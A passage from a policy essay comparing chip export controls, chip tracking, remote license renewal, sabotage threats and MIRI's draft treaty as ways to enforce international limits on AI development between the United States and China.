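They recommend combining several weaker measures, including regular diplomacy. Officials can give assurances they don't mean, but years of consistent contact would give a rival some evidence about American aims and give Washington some warning if its assurances were failing.

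A government convinced of the danger would want proof that every American AI system it knew about had the promised restrictions, and that there were no secret ones. Patell and Guest note that ruling out secret systems might mean tracking large amounts of compute across the United States. A limit on AI development would require nearly the same monitoring, so a country willing to accept such monitoring to reassure a rival could probably accept an enforceable limit too.

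## Sabotage threats compared with enforcement through chips

Refusing to sell a rival chips is much less likely to start a war than attacking its data centers, but it is slower, and smugglers can get around it. The table compares the two tools. Chip enforcement includes refusals to sell and deals that make supply depend on keeping to a limit.

| Test | Chip enforcement | Sabotage threat |
|---|---|---|
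| What the rival must depend on | Foreign chips, memory or chipmaking machines | Sites that an attacker can find and reach |
| What the enforcing state must observe | Where chips go and, in a conditional deal, how the buyer uses them | What a project is doing, and where |
| Speed | Months to years, or weeks if chips need renewed authorization | Hours to days, after long preparation |
| Small steps | Many | Few between cyberattack and physical attack |
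| Reversal | Sales can resume | Interference can stop, but destroyed chips are gone |
| Who else suffers | Chip sellers, and ordinary users of AI in the buyer's country | People near the site or relying on it, and far more if war follows |
| Likely retaliation | Trade restrictions | Counter-sabotage, possibly war |
| How long the tool lasts | Until the rival's own chips are adequate | Until the rival can protect its sites or replace its losses quickly |

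A flat ban on sales needs the least intelligence work, because the seller has to know where its chips end up but not what anyone computes with them. Under a conditional deal, the seller also has to find out whether the buyer has crossed the limit. A mistake is still fairly easy to correct, because the seller can hold back one shipment, investigate, and send the chips later. A saboteur who misjudges a project can't undo the damage to its data center.

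Chip controls mildly harm many people. Nvidia and its suppliers lose sales, while Chinese hospitals and software companies pay more for computing or go without. A strike on a remote data center might hurt far fewer people, unless it led to a war.

### Licenses and the ways around them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, can adjust its licensing in small steps. It used to presume it would refuse licenses to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. The conditions include enough supply for American buyers, independent testing in the United States, and checks on customers and remote users, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. A government could add a condition limiting the buyer's AI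 projects, but the firm's summary lists no such limit.

A Chinese company can use chips without importing them by buying them through a foreign subsidiary or renting them in another country. Sales to such subsidiaries have needed a license since November 2023, but two and a half years later BIS still thought it had to clarify this in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

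Renting chips remained a way around the controls for about four years. On November 16, BIS announced a rule to stop it, amid concern that China could rent advanced Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia (CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, 2026). The rule restricts exports to data centers that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes (ChinaTechNews, *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, 2026). Sellers also need new licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with pending sales have 90 days to get a license (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

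The rule came during a controversy over Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore. American investigators began looking at Megaspeed in 2024, as part of an inquiry into companies suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have reached China.

Nobody has publicly established how many chips went to China, but a rough calculation gives a sense of the scale. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, $12 billion would buy about 380,000 of them. If a third of those had gone to China, that third would roughly match what Huawei can make this year using only Chinese memory.

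House Democrats want records of the investigation, and lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Two years is a long time to investigate one buyer when the computing power of new chips doubles every nine months.

### Chips that report where they are

*Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says that large-scale smuggling undermines chip export controls, and it assesses location checks as a way to enforce them. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require such checks. These could be inspections, statements by the companies, or signals that show where a chip is.

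One kind of signal check relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away. A server in Singapore could confirm this way that a chip isn't in China. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. The chip also needs a secret key so that another machine near the server can't answer for it.

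In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association publicly called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could track the chips. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

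The Chip Security Act, which negotiators were considering in mid-November for the annual defense bill, could still produce weak checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), by Laiba Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, examines the version that a House committee passed in March. She points out that it gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism, and that "periodic" inspection would qualify. Owners who know when inspectors are coming can move smuggled chips first, so she argues for random or very short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections.

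Tracking also does little about chips that smugglers have already delivered. Scher and colleagues expect that owners whose chips are in unknown places could avoid remote checks, for instance by refusing to update the chips' built-in software. And the seller can't learn from a location check whether a chip is running a chatbot or training a forbidden model.

Remote authorization, described earlier, would let the seller turn chips off by refusing to renew their licenses. If each license lasted 30 days and the renewal dates were evenly spread, half the chips would stop within 15 days of a refusal and the rest within 30. Enforcement through chips would then be almost as fast as sabotage and wouldn't destroy anything.

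A country has reason to refuse such chips, because they would let a foreign government shut down its hospitals and banks, and the locations they report could help an attacker choose targets. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American calls for tracking. Controls strong enough to stop a project quickly therefore give China more reason to use Huawei's chips, which the United States can't shut off through licensing.

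### China's answer with minerals

China can restrict exports too. It began controlling sales of some rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, in April 2025. That September, BIS extended its trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Ten days later, China greatly expanded its own controls and added some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. If China reinstated its mineral controls, it could halt production of everything from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets, according to an article from The Conversation that Alternet reprinted as *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026).

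After the two countries' presidents met in South Korea, China paused the October measures for a year, and the United States paused its ownership rule for the same period through BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). The United States kept its main restrictions on chips, but it gave up an export control, at least temporarily, partly to keep Chinese minerals flowing.

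The truce is fragile. China has extended its pause on new rare earth controls only until January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that a separate suspension, covering minerals used in electronics such as gallium and germanium, now runs until January 27, 2027. News of that extension came about a week after Washington announced its rule on rented chips, so the rule evidently didn't end the truce.

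Mineral leverage also weakens as buyers find other suppliers. After China cut rare earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan reduced its dependence on China from roughly 90% to 60% over the next decade. In the short term, though, the possible loss of minerals makes cutting off chips riskier. A government trying to enforce an AI limit by cutting off chips should expect a trade fight, and might give in first.

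Still, this retaliation is mild compared with what a physical attack might provoke. Each side answered trade restrictions with more trade restrictions, which it could lift within weeks.

### Whether a threat can replace the controls

Chip controls limit how much compute a rival can accumulate. They work continuously and in peacetime, whatever the rival's leaders believe, and they slow even projects that nobody has detected. A sabotage threat tries to change what those leaders intend to do with their capacity, without reducing the capacity itself. The threatening state gives up very little if they comply, but if they defy the threat, it has to attack or reveal that it was bluffing.

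A sabotage threat can also lose its effect more suddenly than chip controls. Smuggling weakens the controls, but China still has fewer chips than it would if anyone could sell to it freely. With a threat, a small drop in the chance of success can end deterrence. Under the inequality given earlier, if a project is worth 100 and the punishment is 30, an 80% chance of successful sabotage deters a racing state, but a 75% chance doesn't.

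Unlike enforcement through chips, sabotage can stop a project within days and can hurt a state that buys nothing from abroad. Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden malicious code in an American model, or claim to have done so. The United States might then not trust the model for military work, and new chips would not solve that problem.

A government that replaced chip controls with sabotage threats would need better intelligence, run a greater risk of war, and lose its protection against projects it failed to notice. Threats are therefore a poor substitute for controls, though they might be useful in an emergency that trade measures are too slow to stop.

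### How the two tools reinforce each other

A chip cut-off makes the damage from an attack last longer. For example, suppose a state's total compute would double every year without interference, an attack would destroy 90% of its existing chips, and a cut-off would stop all its chip imports. The table shows the state's compute as a share of what it would otherwise have had, first if it imports 90% of its new chips and then if it imports 10%.

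| Measure | Imports 90%, after one year | Imports 90%, after three years | Imports 10%, after one year | Imports 10%, after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off only | 55% | 21% | 95% | 91% |
| Attack only | 55% | 89% | 55% | 89% |
| Both | 10% | 10% | 50% | 80% |

After an attack alone, either state would regain its original amount of compute in about 11 months. With a cut-off as well, the state that imports its chips would need about 40 months, and the state that makes most of its own would need about 12.

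These cases are invented, and an attack on that scale may be impossible without nuclear weapons. The calculation also assumes that domestic factories keep growing at the same rate. Withholding foreign chipmaking machines and spare parts would slow China's recovery even if China no longer imported finished chips.

A rival's own chip industry therefore weakens both export controls and sabotage. By the time export controls lose their leverage, an attack would also have lost much of its lasting effect.

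Conversely, preserving export leverage makes a sabotage threat stronger. Selling a rival more chips might help preserve that leverage by taking customers from Huawei, but the extra compute would also help the rival survive an attack. Chips that need renewed authorization would ease this dilemma if the rival agreed to buy them.

### Moving the red line to factories and large sites

Abecassis suggests a red line at chip factories or large data centers, which would forestall advanced AI altogether rather than deter its final stages. In MIRI's essay on MAIM, he accepts that this would delay some of AI's other benefits. Barnett and Scher go further and suggest that countries dismantle data centers and chip factories so that nobody could build a dangerous system quickly. They compare this to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great powers scrapped warships.

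Such a line is easier to monitor because a chip factory takes years to build, and the most advanced ones need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A rival could check its information, negotiate and try trade measures before deciding whether to attack.

But a factory that makes AI chips can also make phone processors, and a data center can serve hospitals as well as researchers. An early limit can also cover a great deal. MIRI's draft treaty would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a group of that size to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, and China's total compute is equivalent to about 125,000 such clusters. Enforcing that limit through inspections would be ambitious, and threatening to sabotage everything above it would be absurd.

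A threatening state could set its limit far higher, for instance at a site the size of Horinger. Almost no one would exceed that limit at first, but it would soon become too loose. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year. If a site with 81,000 H100-equivalents were the smallest that could support a dangerous project today, one with 3,000 would be enough in three years. The threatening state would have to keep lowering the limit, and each time more companies and universities would exceed it.

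Both countries have already crossed most of the red lines that a threat might set. The United States has the Colossus 2 data center, and China makes advanced chips at SMIC. A country making a threat would therefore be demanding that its rival give something up, not just warning it against starting. If China set its red line at advanced chip factories, its threat would also apply to Taiwan, where most of the American companies' AI chips come from.

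Finally, a government may not risk a war while the danger is still remote, and its claim of self-defense would be weaker then. An early line is more useful as a trigger for trade measures. The United States already withholds chipmaking machines from China at this stage, without threatening military strikes.

### Force authorized by an agreement

MIRI's draft treaty would make the use of force part of an international agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition and at first make up its Executive Council, which would govern by consensus. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit below what DeepSeek's R1 used, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories, and any factory they could not monitor would have to close.

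The draft sets out how the parties would deal with a suspected violation:

1. Any party can raise a concern. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself.
2. The accuser can ask for an inspection. If the Executive Council agrees, the host must open the site within 24 hours. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".
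4. Protective Actions can include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, states must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
5. The attacker has to explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. It can't use the attack to take territory or change a government.
6. The council reviews the attack afterward. The other parties promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation or to retaliate.

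This would fix several weaknesses of a threat made by one state. The parties would have agreed on the limit beforehand, so the accused couldn't claim ignorance. Inspectors could clear up a false alarm within days. The attacker would also have promised to end its sabotage once the project stopped, which would give the target a reason to comply.

The draft works much less well if the violator is the United States or China. The council needs consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory or a finding against itself. The draft therefore lets any party take Protective Actions on "credible evidence", without the council's approval. One nuclear power would then decide alone whether to attack another, as under MAIM.

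The promise not to retaliate might not hold after a real attack. It covers only "measured" actions that meet the draft treaty's conditions, and the victim could say that the attack didn't meet them. The legal basis is also uncertain, because the UN Charter overrides conflicting treaties and the draft depends on a broad reading of the charter's right of self-defense. Still, a state that had signed the treaty would find it harder to call such an attack unprovoked.

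The draft also tries to keep states from quitting to race for superintelligence. A state that leaves must give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It remains open to attack if it later tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. A superpower with its own chip factories would be even harder to hold to these terms.

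The United States and China would be on the same side against a smaller country. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud access could deter and detect superintelligence projects in countries outside the agreement. Such a country would probably depend on foreign chips, so the coalition might never need to use force. The draft seems strongest when applied to these countries, but MAIM was meant to solve a different problem.

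Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches as a multilateral alternative to sabotage. One possible design would require both governments to sign each renewal of the chip licenses described above. Either could then stop the other's chips by refusing to sign, without a missile strike. But either could also abuse that power in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan. If a shutdown required both signatures, the violator could block it by withholding its own. Giving votes to several other governments might avoid both problems, although the superpowers would be reluctant to let them decide.

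Any joint off-switch has to be in domestic chips as well as imported ones. Inspectors would need access to every factory, and confidence that no hidden factory was making chips without the switch. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low if the world builds and uses such an off-switch, and high under threats of sabotage. The low rating assumes that the great powers have already agreed to such an arrangement, which they currently show little sign of accepting.

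### A chip-independent state breaks a compute limit

Suppose two rival powers have agreed to cap training runs at 10²⁵ operations. One of them owns 2 million H100-equivalents and makes 90% of its new chips itself. It secretly starts a run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 of its chips. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, the run passes the cap on the third day and finishes on the 29th.

Suppose the other power finds out on day 5, which would take very good intelligence work. Under the timetable in MIRI's draft, the accused state would have until day 10 to explain itself, and it could refuse an inspection. Even if it agreed to one at once, inspectors might arrive on day 11, when the run would have used almost four times the permitted compute.

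Stopping chip exports would do almost nothing in the first month, because it would reduce the violator's total compute by less than 1%. Letting renewable licenses lapse could turn off the violator's imported chips, but it could run the project on its domestic chips. A joint off-switch might stop the run in time if it were built into the domestic chips and the violator hadn't disabled it.

Sabotage could also work in time if the threatening state confirmed the violation, decided to attack a nuclear power, and carried out the attack in the 24 days before the run finished. A cyberattack might interrupt the run for days or weeks. A missile attack could destroy all 100,000 chips, but those are only 5% of the violator's total, and the violator could restart the run elsewhere from a saved copy.

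If the run did finish, the violator could copy the model, so destroying the original data center would no longer remove the danger. Scher and colleagues point out that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control where it runs as well as what anyone trains, which takes more invasive measures.

At the end of the first year of the export cut-off, the violator would still have 95% of the compute it had planned. Broader sanctions would probably hurt it more than the loss of chips. An attack that destroyed 90% of its chips would set it back by about a year, but would mean something close to a full war. Smaller acts of sabotage might keep slowing the project, but each would give the violator another reason to protect its sites and strike back.

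After three years, the violator would have 91% of its planned compute under a cut-off alone, or 80% if its rival had also destroyed nine-tenths of the violator's chips at the start. If algorithms had kept improving threefold a year, a model as capable as the one that broke the limit would need only about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the violator could train one without exceeding the limit.

The cap would have to fall to about 4 × 10²³ operations to be as strict as it was at the start. The other power would have to persuade the violator to accept the lower cap, and an offer to resume chip sales would give it very little leverage. If the violator had imported 90% of its new chips, the cut-off alone would have left it with 21% of its planned compute by then, and the same offer would give the other power much more leverage.
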